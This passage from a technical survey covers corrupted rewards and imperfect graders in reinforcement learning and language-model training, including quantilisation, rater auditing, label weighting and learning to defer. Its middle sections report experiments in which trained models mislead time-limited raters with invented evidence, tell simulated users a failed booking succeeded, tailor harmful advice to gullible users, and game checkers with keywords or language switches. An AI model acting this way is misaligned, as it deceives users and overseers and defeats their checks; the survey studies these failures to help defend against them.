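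If no such feedback is available, an agent can reduce its risk by not always choosing the option with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse a *quantilising* agent, an idea from earlier work by Taylor. It visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If only a few of the listed states are corrupt, it will probably pick one that isn't corrupt.

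Suppose that at most q of N states are corrupt. If the agent chooses δ = 1 − √(q/N), its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. The guarantee holds only if the agent can reach every state and stay there, and if good states are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The paper also gives a more general guarantee for agents that have to keep moving, but it can be much weaker.

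The experiment used a grid with 25 positions. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
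| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but usually received far more true reward. The results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to choose the corrupt tile stayed there.

With two or four goal tiles, the averages are close to what a random choice would give. For example, two goal tiles and one corrupt tile should yield 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6. With one goal tile, the expected value is 0.45, but the agents with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 earned much less. The rule for choosing a tile does not explain the shortfall, because both tiles exceed both thresholds. Most of the grid was worth only 0.1, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's condition that good states are common. It shows that random choice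 can help outside the theorem's conditions, but it does not test the guarantee.

Random choice works less well when false successes are almost as common as real ones. In the drawer task, the initial policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong one in 14.1%, and Robometer gave both outcomes nearly the same average score. An agent that chose randomly between these two outcomes in proportion to their frequency would still open the wrong drawer about 45% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so weakening the optimisation by stopping earlier would have reduced these failures but not eliminated them.

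## Human raters and automated graders of language model answers

Developers also use Christiano and colleagues' method to train language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare answers instead of clips. The state is the question, the conversation so far and anything the text reveals about the user, and the action is the answer.

A grader can approve a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or mark a correct one as wrong (a *false rejection*). As with the false grasps, overall accuracy can change with the mix of correct and wrong answers even when both error rates stay the same.

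Raters' error rates also vary with the question and the answer. A rater who could not have solved the question has to judge by other signs, such as how confident the answer sounds. A long answer takes more time to check, so a fixed time limit leaves more of it unchecked. Knowledge of a subject helps only on questions about that subject. The question determines the subject and difficulty, but training can change the length and style of the model's answers.

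### Three minutes to check an argument

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model changes raters' errors. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about fifteen minutes to read the whole passage. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

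For question answering, the experimenters tried two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and the task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the experimenters rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. For each task, human raters then judged the answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training.

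| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Rating errors, before → after | False acceptances, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness hardly changed. In the task-specific version, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions cannot explain the increase. The questions, which are the state here, stayed the same, but the new answers were harder to judge.

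The other two columns show roughly how the extra errors divide. If correctness had not changed, wrong answers that raters accepted would have risen by 14.4 percentage points as a share of all programs, which accounts for the whole increase in errors. With the task-specific reward model, that share would have risen by 10.8 points, and correct answers that raters rejected would have risen by about 5 points.

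Raters did not put less effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the version, so a few gullible people cannot account for the result.

The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that raters found convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on three to five tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the full tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a rater wrote.

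When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct reward instead, correctness improved and the models misled raters far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer models.

### Users who reward harmful advice

A chatbot can also learn from its own users' ratings, and users differ in what they reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made the replies that users liked more probable and those they disliked less probable.

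When harmful replies could win the approval of every simulated user, the chatbot began giving such replies within a few rounds. In one setting, the ticket-booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about an error, and the chatbot began reporting that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then gave only some users this weakness, in a setting that resembled therapy. Background text implied that these "gameable" users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the text gave a different cue instead of implying gullibility.

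The arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. If p(u) is the share of users of type u, and r(u, a_u) is the average rating they give to the answer they receive, the overall rating is

Σ p(u) r(u, a_u).

If the conversation reveals the user's type, the model can tailor its answer to that type, and the best-rated answer does not depend on how rare the type is. Suppose 2% of users approve only of harmful advice and the rest approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, while tailoring the advice earns 100%. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from, but tailoring still earns more reward. If the model could not tell the users apart, it would earn the most approval by giving everyone good advice.

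An average over all users can easily miss harmful advice given only to gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with them and in none of the others, the overall rate is 1.8%. A random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no gameable user. The average rating goes up, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. Public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users, probably because their questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful advice.

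Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was adding safety examples, which did little to reduce the harm even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but improved the benchmark scores. The second was having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from falsely reporting success to discouraging users from travelling, which the filter was less able to detect. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but training on the remaining borderline cases still produced a harmful chatbot.

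Since the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how many real people would rate answers this way. This particular risk is also lower with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

### Answer checkers and program tests

For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace raters with programs that check the answer, an approach called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors these programs make.

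Checkers that compare a model's answer with a stored one mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A simple checker may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

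Program tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program should do. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong. Whether tests wrongly accept or wrongly reject programs also depends on who writes the tests. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

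False acceptances by real tests do not always harm training. Incomplete MBPP tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points. The false acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the model had apparently not learned a reliable way to trigger them.

### Judges without an answer key

A language model that grades answers is called a *judge*. A judge can be very accurate when it is given the correct answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct answers to mathematics problems and compared its verdicts with a rule-based check on 70,431 attempts. The two agreed 99.31% of the time. GPT-5 was more lenient in 0.50% of cases and stricter in 0.19%. The problems had whole-number answers, which are the easiest kind to compare.

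A judge that isn't given the answer has to work out whether a solution is right. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as judges of solutions to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The same 15 models wrote the solutions, and a problem's difficulty was measured by how often the models solved it.

False rejections depended mainly on the problem. Gupta and Joshi reported a false rejection rate in these experiments of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a judge that got a hard problem wrong would reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

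False acceptances depended more on which model had written the solution. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model attempted the same problems, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Wrong solutions by weak models contained contradictions or simple arithmetic errors, while those by strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake.

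These rates determine how informative a judge's approval is. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and the judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the judge also accepts 32% of the wrong ones, about 82% of accepted solutions are correct. If it accepts 83% of the wrong ones, only 63% are, barely more than the 60% without a judge. A judge chosen for its accuracy on an early version of a model may therefore become much less useful as the model improves, although Zhou and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts.

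Accuracy also varies between problems, which an average does not show. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% on items the benchmark classed as ambiguous. These items accounted for about 8% of the judgements but 359 of the 406 errors.

### Training with constant error rates

Let ρ₀ be the false acceptance rate and ρ₁ the false rejection rate. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, wrong answers earn ρ₀ on average and correct ones earn 1 − ρ₁. The difference is

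J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

RLVR usually samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. In an analysis by Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, constant error rates slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is 0 and reverse it when J is negative. False acceptances did somewhat more damage than false rejections in their programming experiments. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when false rejections were more common and 14.6 when false acceptances were, compared with 20.8 without errors.

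Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. Lv and colleagues, also in the review, reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to correct training. Gupta and Joshi report that their rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%. J was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. One of the paper's corrections, of the type that Wang, Liu and Li had developed for games, subtracts ρ₀ from each reward and divides the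 result by J. This correction has to come after the step that compares each answer with its group, because that step would cancel any constant shift or scaling of the rewards.

The other correction needs only the false rejection rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1. If ρ₁ is 0.2, a correct answer gets +0.2 four times out of five and −0.8 the fifth time, which averages to 0. Wrong answers get a negative weight on average, so training makes them less probable. Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₁ during training by sending a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with the errors of real checkers.

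Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the content of answers, so error rates are only averages. When they tested false rejections that depended on the answer's format, the second correction still raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. That correction did not help, even with the true error rates, in another group's experiment where the stored answers were the model's own typical mistakes.

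J can also vary by question. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, and equals (1 + J)/2. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, it was below one half, so J was negative. Training on those verdicts would favour wrong answers to the hard problems, even if J were positive on average. The model learns more slowly on questions where J is smaller but still positive.

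### Errors that depend on the answer

Errors tied to features of the answer are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce those features. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with known answers. With a perfect checker, training raised the accuracy of two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the checker.

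| Error added to the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections, at 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong results close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
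| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When the checker rejected answers in English, almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen then got around the checker by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by adding repeated English words that interfered with the language detector. Both kept improving at arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model cannot get around it by answering differently, so it cannot learn from those questions.

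False acceptances did lasting damage. Suppose a group of four answers contains one correct answer, one wrong answer with the word "python" and two other wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training favours the first two equally. At the start, the model solves only one problem in five, so writing "python" earns the reward more reliably than trying to calculate. Once all four answers contain the word, they all score 1, and comparing each with the group average provides no further signal.

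The two keywords had different effects because the model put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working, but with "python" it wrote code that was never run and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a feature's *conditional advantage*, which is how far answers containing the feature score above or below their group, on average, under a perfect checker. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Rewarding a common phrase made accuracy collapse if the phrase's conditional advantage was negative and level off if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training. A designer could calculate conditional advantage before training, as with Luo and colleagues' check on robot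 reward models, but only for a feature the designer already suspects.

The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted wrong results on only one side of the correct value, either too high or too low, instead of on both. This halved the range of wrong results it accepted but made the outcome worse, because the reward then pushed the model's results in one direction.

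Using a perfect checker in one training step out of ten mostly restored learning where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the keyword and combined it with correct working.

Real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge tended to approve phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training on mathematics collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

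### More time and better-informed graders

More time should help raters who run out of it, but Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits. Their task-specific reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, yet false acceptances still rose to 65.1% among raters who had three minutes. The reward model may not have captured all the benefit of the extra time. For automated judges, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy on the ambiguous items, where most of the errors occurred, was 64.5% at the low level and 64.2% at the default, so more effort did not improve accuracy there.

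Wen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several aids for raters, including written critiques, debates between models and automatically generated tests. They note that most work on such aids had not measured how well they expose subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

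A second grader works well when the first one errs mainly in one direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends answers to a small language model only if the rule-based checker has rejected them. The method improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The small model can correct false rejections, but it can also accept wrong answers that the checker had rightly rejected. The developers did not report how often this happened.

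Having several judges vote helps little if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 errors that a specialised grading model had made with high confidence on medical answers. Language model judges repeated these errors 16 times, compared with about nine expected repeats, and 13 of the 16 were false acceptances.

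Developers can also train a judge on the tricks that models have found. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found phrases that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Graders that can say they are unsure

Letting a grader abstain removes errors only if the grader is unsure when it is wrong. Wen and colleagues had raters state their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%. After the model was trained, raters approved more of its wrong arguments with 100% confidence and more of its wrong programs with 75% confidence. An "unsure" option would have left these errors in place. The payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing 50%, so their answers may overstate how sure they were.

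Abstaining also discards information. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. When the correct answer to a question was chosen by a vote over several answers, using the checker to adjust the weight of each vote improved training in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using it to throw answers out made training worse.

A reward model could similarly give a range with each score. Training would then use a cautious value, such as the predicted reward minus the uncertainty. Suppose an odd answer scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and a familiar, correct one scores 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The cautious values are 0.5 and 0.6, so training favours the familiar answer. But a fluent argument with invented statistics may resemble thousands of answers that raters approved. If it scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.05, its cautious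 value is 0.85, and training still favours it. The errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were also made with high confidence, so a penalty for uncertainty would have done little against them.

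## Estimating, using and checking trust that varies by state

Since a grader can be confident and wrong, a designer needs outside evidence of where it makes errors. An audit can provide this by using a trusted reference to find the correct labels for a sample of cases, then counting how often the grader agrees. Audited labels are expensive, so the designer has to decide how finely to divide them.

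### How finely to divide an audit

Suppose a designer can audit 400 labels from a camera that watches a robot arm in 16 positions, and the arm blocks the camera's view in six. If the camera is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the accuracy measured on n labels has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy. The table assumes an accuracy of 80% and an equal number of labels per position.

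| Trust depends on | Number of estimates | Labels per estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and action (five actions) | 80 | 5 | 18 points |
| Position | 16 | 25 | 8 points |
| Whether the view is obstructed | 2 | 150 obstructed, 250 clear | 3.3 and 2.5 points |
| Nothing | 1 | 400 | 2 points |

Pooling by view keeps the standard error at or below about 4 points at any accuracy, but it hides differences within each group. Suppose the camera is right 15% of the time in four positions where the arm hides the whole cup, and 60% of the time in two where it hides part of it. The audit then finds an accuracy of 30% for the group. If a learner reverses every label in obstructed positions, accuracy rises from 15% to 85% in the four fully hidden positions but falls from 60% to 40% in the other two.

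A compromise is to estimate each position separately and pull the result toward the group's average, as if the position had k extra labels with the group's accuracy. If the group's accuracy is 30% and k = 10, a partly hidden position with 15 correct labels out of 25 gets an estimate of (15 + 3)/(25 + 10), or 51%. A fully hidden position with 4 correct labels out of 25 gets 20%. The learner would then ignore labels from the partly hidden position and reverse those from the fully hidden one. The more the positions in a group differ, the smaller k should be.

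The designer often knows enough about a source to choose the groups before the audit. The designer can tell from the arm's geometry which positions block the camera, and from the joint limits where a teacher who doesn't know them will give bad advice. Islam and colleagues name blur, occlusion, missing information and measurement errors as causes of ambiguity worth studying separately, and these are reasonable features to start with.

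An algorithm can also look for the groups. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) divides the space of situations into regions and learns a separate model of the experts in each, using the outcomes of earlier decisions. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the closer two cases are, the more similar their error rates, which fails at the edge of an occlusion.

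### Choosing which labels to audit

If the designer audits 400 of the robot's steps at random and only 10% of steps are in obstructed positions, about 40 of the audited labels come from those positions. If 30% of the labels there are correct, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 7 percentage points. Auditing 200 labels from obstructed positions and 200 from the rest reduces it to 3 points. The designer can still calculate the overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the robot's steps.

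Part of the audit should be random within each group, because the designer's list of known limits may be incomplete. Letting the learner choose which labels to check should not replace this random selection. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent requests feedback after each episode only on the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about, which makes learning more efficient. But if a source repeats the same wrong label, the learner becomes certain and would never select that case for an audit.

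If 25 audited labels contain no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. A source with an error rate of 11% would produce 25 correct labels in a row about 5% of the time.

### Turning an error rate into a weight

Bayes' rule determines how much a label should count once the designer has estimated its error rate, ε. A source labels a good action "right" with probability 1−ε and a bad action "right" with probability ε. A "right" label therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by (1−ε)/ε. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into an addition:

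new log-odds = old log-odds + w, where w = ln((1−ε)/ε).

A "wrong" label subtracts w.

| Error rate ε | Weight w | Probability that the action is good after one "right" label, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | 10% |

Policy Shaping adds up labels in the same way, but gives every label the weight ln(C/(1−C)). Suppose a camera with a clear view (ε = 0.05) labels a move "right", and the move also receives three independent "wrong" labels with ε = 0.3. The correct total is 2.94 − 2.54 = 0.40, which gives a 60% probability that the move is good. With C = 0.8 for all four labels, the probability is 6%.

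The two kinds of error may have different rates. If e₊ is the error rate on good actions and e₋ the error rate on bad ones, a "right" label adds ln((1−e₊)/e₋) and a "wrong" label adds ln(e₊/(1−e₋)). Suppose a camera has lost sight of the cup and labels every action "wrong". Then e₊ is 1 and e₋ is 0, so each label adds ln(1/1) = 0. If three of five actions are bad, the formula with a single ε would give these labels some weight, because the camera is 60% accurate. An audit should therefore count errors on good and bad actions separately.

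REPaIR keeps, discards or inverts labels, which is a coarse version of this rule with only three weights: a fixed positive value, zero, and the negative of that value. It gives all kept labels the same weight, although a label with a 5% error rate should get about three and a half times the weight of one with a 30% error rate.

### Evidence needed to invert a label

Inverting labels requires stronger evidence than discarding them, because a learner that wrongly discards good labels only loses information, while one that wrongly inverts them learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose an audit of one state finds four errors in five labels. If all error rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is still an 11% chance that the source is right more often than wrong in that state. With 20 errors in 25 labels, the chance is about 0.1%.

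The designer can build this caution into the weight by adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each count. Four errors in five labels then give an ε of 5/7 and a weight of −0.92 instead of −1.39. The adjustment also prevents an infinite weight when the audit finds no errors.

Inverting a label is most useful when there are only two possible answers. If a teacher who is usually wrong says "go left", the learner can conclude that left is probably a bad move, but it doesn't learn which of the other moves is best.

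### Labels that share a cause

Adding the weights assumes that, for a given action, each label is right or wrong independently of the others. Eleven independent "right" labels with ε = 0.3 add 11 × 0.85 = 9.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. If all 11 come from the same still image, they contain no more information than one label, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 7/3.

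More generally, suppose that with probability q a common cause, such as a misleading view, makes all the labels wrong. Agreement among any number of labels can then multiply the odds by at most (1−q)/q. For source B, which is always wrong in 20% of states, q is 0.2 and the limit is 4. The learner should therefore group labels that share a camera position, teacher or instructions, and count each group roughly once unless there is evidence that the errors within the group are independent.

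### Asking a different teacher

When more labels from the same source would add little, the learner can ask a teacher who knows that part of the task better. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested how much this helps in *The Expertise Problem*. They multiplied the returns in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability β that depends on the teacher and the two clips. A teacher with β = 0 guesses, and one with β = 1 follows the usual formula. If one clip is better by 1 point, the teacher picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

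In one experiment, four simulated teachers, each most reliable in a different region of the task, provided the labels used to train PEBBLE. Always asking the most reliable teacher for each pair raised the final reward, averaged over five runs, from 259 to 890 in a walking task and from 396 to 756 in balancing a pole on a cart. Chance could explain the pole-balancing difference, since the standard deviations were above 330, but the walking result is much clearer.

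Some pairs had no good teacher because the two clips came from different areas of expertise. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoids this, but such pairs can be uninformative. Selecting similar clips raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing score to 580. When the selection also favoured pairs on which the reward models disagreed, the scores were 939 for walking and 794 for pole-balancing.

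The experimenters gave the learner each teacher's true β, which they acknowledge no algorithm can observe in real people. The results therefore show how much knowing a teacher's expertise could help, but not how to estimate it.

A less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that an almost perfect teacher picks the better item whether it is slightly or much better. A less reliable teacher makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the frequency of those mistakes reveals the size of the difference. With β = 0.5, for example, a teacher picks the better item 62% of the time if it leads by 1 point and 88% of the time if it leads by 4.

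In the main experiment, a simulated system recommended conferences to a student. At each step, it either made a recommendation, which received a score it could not see, or asked one of three professors to compare two types of paper. A planning algorithm that chose which professor to ask scored higher than one assigned a professor at random, which usually failed to identify the best conference. Each professor's β was the same for every question, so the experiment did not cover teachers who are more reliable on some questions than on others.

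Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each teacher a separate β for each category of question. Their algorithm chooses the question and the teacher together. If p is the probability that the teacher prefers one of the two answers, the information in that teacher's choice is proportional to

β² p(1−p).

For answers that differ by 1 point, this equals 0.20 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 2 and 0.17 at β = 5, so a moderately reliable teacher is the most informative here. The algorithm also considers which features of the answers differ, so it doesn't keep asking about those it has already learned. It chooses the combination that most reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward model.

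In a simulation with 20 teachers, five categories and 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward model's parameters was 3.30 when the algorithm chose neither the questions nor the teachers, 2.16 when it chose only the teachers, 1.48 when it chose only the questions, and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing the questions thus reduced the error more than choosing the teachers did.

Liu and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of language model answers. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then used the ratings to estimate β for each combination of group and topic. Choosing both questions and annotators again led to better predictions of held-out preferences than the alternatives did.

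These estimates assume that all 14 groups are equally reliable on one topic. Doubling every β and halving every reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the method has to fix the scale. Fixing one β would be enough, but Liu and colleagues set β to 1 on that topic for every group. The held-out preferences also came from the same population, so an error that most annotators share would count as correct.

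Selecting teachers by β has another limit. Freedman and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, and Liu and colleagues' simulations use no negative values, so the worst a teacher can do is guess at random. A teacher who confidently sorts by colour does worse than guessing on some objects, and a learner using such a model would take the teacher's consistent answers as a sign of reliability.

### Deferring to an expert or getting a better view

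A system can also hand over the whole decision, an approach called *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, if all mistakes are equally costly and asking is free, the system should defer on case x when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(the system's most probable answer is right | x).

Suppose a system is 85% sure of its answer in every case, while an expert is right 95% of the time in clear cases and 30% in obstructed ones. If 10% of cases are obstructed, the expert averages 88.5%. A rule based on averages would always defer to the expert. The case-by-case rule defers only on clear cases and is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94% of the time.

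One way to apply the rule is to train the classifier, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the data contain two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier trained on all the data tries to fit both groups and handles neither well. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

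They therefore train both parts together, treating "defer" as an extra answer. If p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer and p_d the probability it gives to deferring, the loss on each example is −ln p_y when the expert is wrong and −ln p_y − ln p_d when the expert is right, so the model learns to defer on the kinds of cases the expert gets right. Training requires the correct answer and the expert's answer for each example, so it still depends on a trusted reference.

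Sometimes an expert needs more information to judge a case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose both the expert and the extra information to give that expert, taking the cost of each into account. It shows that learning the two choices with separate losses and then combining them can lead to the wrong decision. For a robot, the extra information could be a picture from a second camera angle. If a rater is right 30% of the time from a blocked angle and 95% of the time from a clear one, the rater is worth asking only with the clear picture.

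*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes tests with experts whose accuracy differs by region and whose expertise and availability change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a method for learning how accurate people are on different cases from feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases.

### What noisy labels alone can reveal

All these methods are easier to apply with an audit. Without one, a learner can sometimes work out the error rates from the labels, but only under strong assumptions. The main result for errors that depend on the case comes from *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023). The *transition matrix* T(x) lists, for case x, the probability of each observed label for each correct label. For two-valued labels, it contains e₊, e₋ and their complements.

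The theorem shows that three labels per case are enough to determine T(x), apart from which answer is which, but two are not. It assumes that the labels are informative, share the same T(x), and are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Two-valued labels are informative if a good action and a bad one have different chances of being labelled "right". *InstanT* (2023) uses the same result to estimate error rates when only some of the training data have labels.

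A small example shows why the third label matters. Two explanations of the same data could be:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that are good | 50% | 20% |
| Good actions labelled "right" | 70% | 100% |
| Bad actions labelled "right" | 10% | 25% |
| One label is "right" | 40% | 40% |
| Two labels are both "right" | 25% | 25% |
| Three labels are all "right" | 17.2% | 21.3% |

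The explanations predict exactly the same data when each action has one or two labels, so labeling more actions would not distinguish them. With three labels per action, they predict different shares of actions labeled "right" all three times.

With three labels, the learner still cannot tell explanation A from its reverse. GLAD has the same ambiguity when there are two possible answers. The learner again has to assume that the source is better than chance, unless it can check a few labels against a trusted reference.

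The theorem also assumes that the correct answer to a case is random, with every answer possible. In the cup task, whether an action is good or bad in a given position is fixed. A robot would have to combine positions and actions that share the same error rates, so the problem of choosing groups returns.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Three labels from the same blocked view are all wrong together, so they provide no more evidence than one. Three cameras at different angles would have more independent errors, though they would probably differ in accuracy. The proof uses Kruskal's theorem, which allows for such differences but still requires independence.

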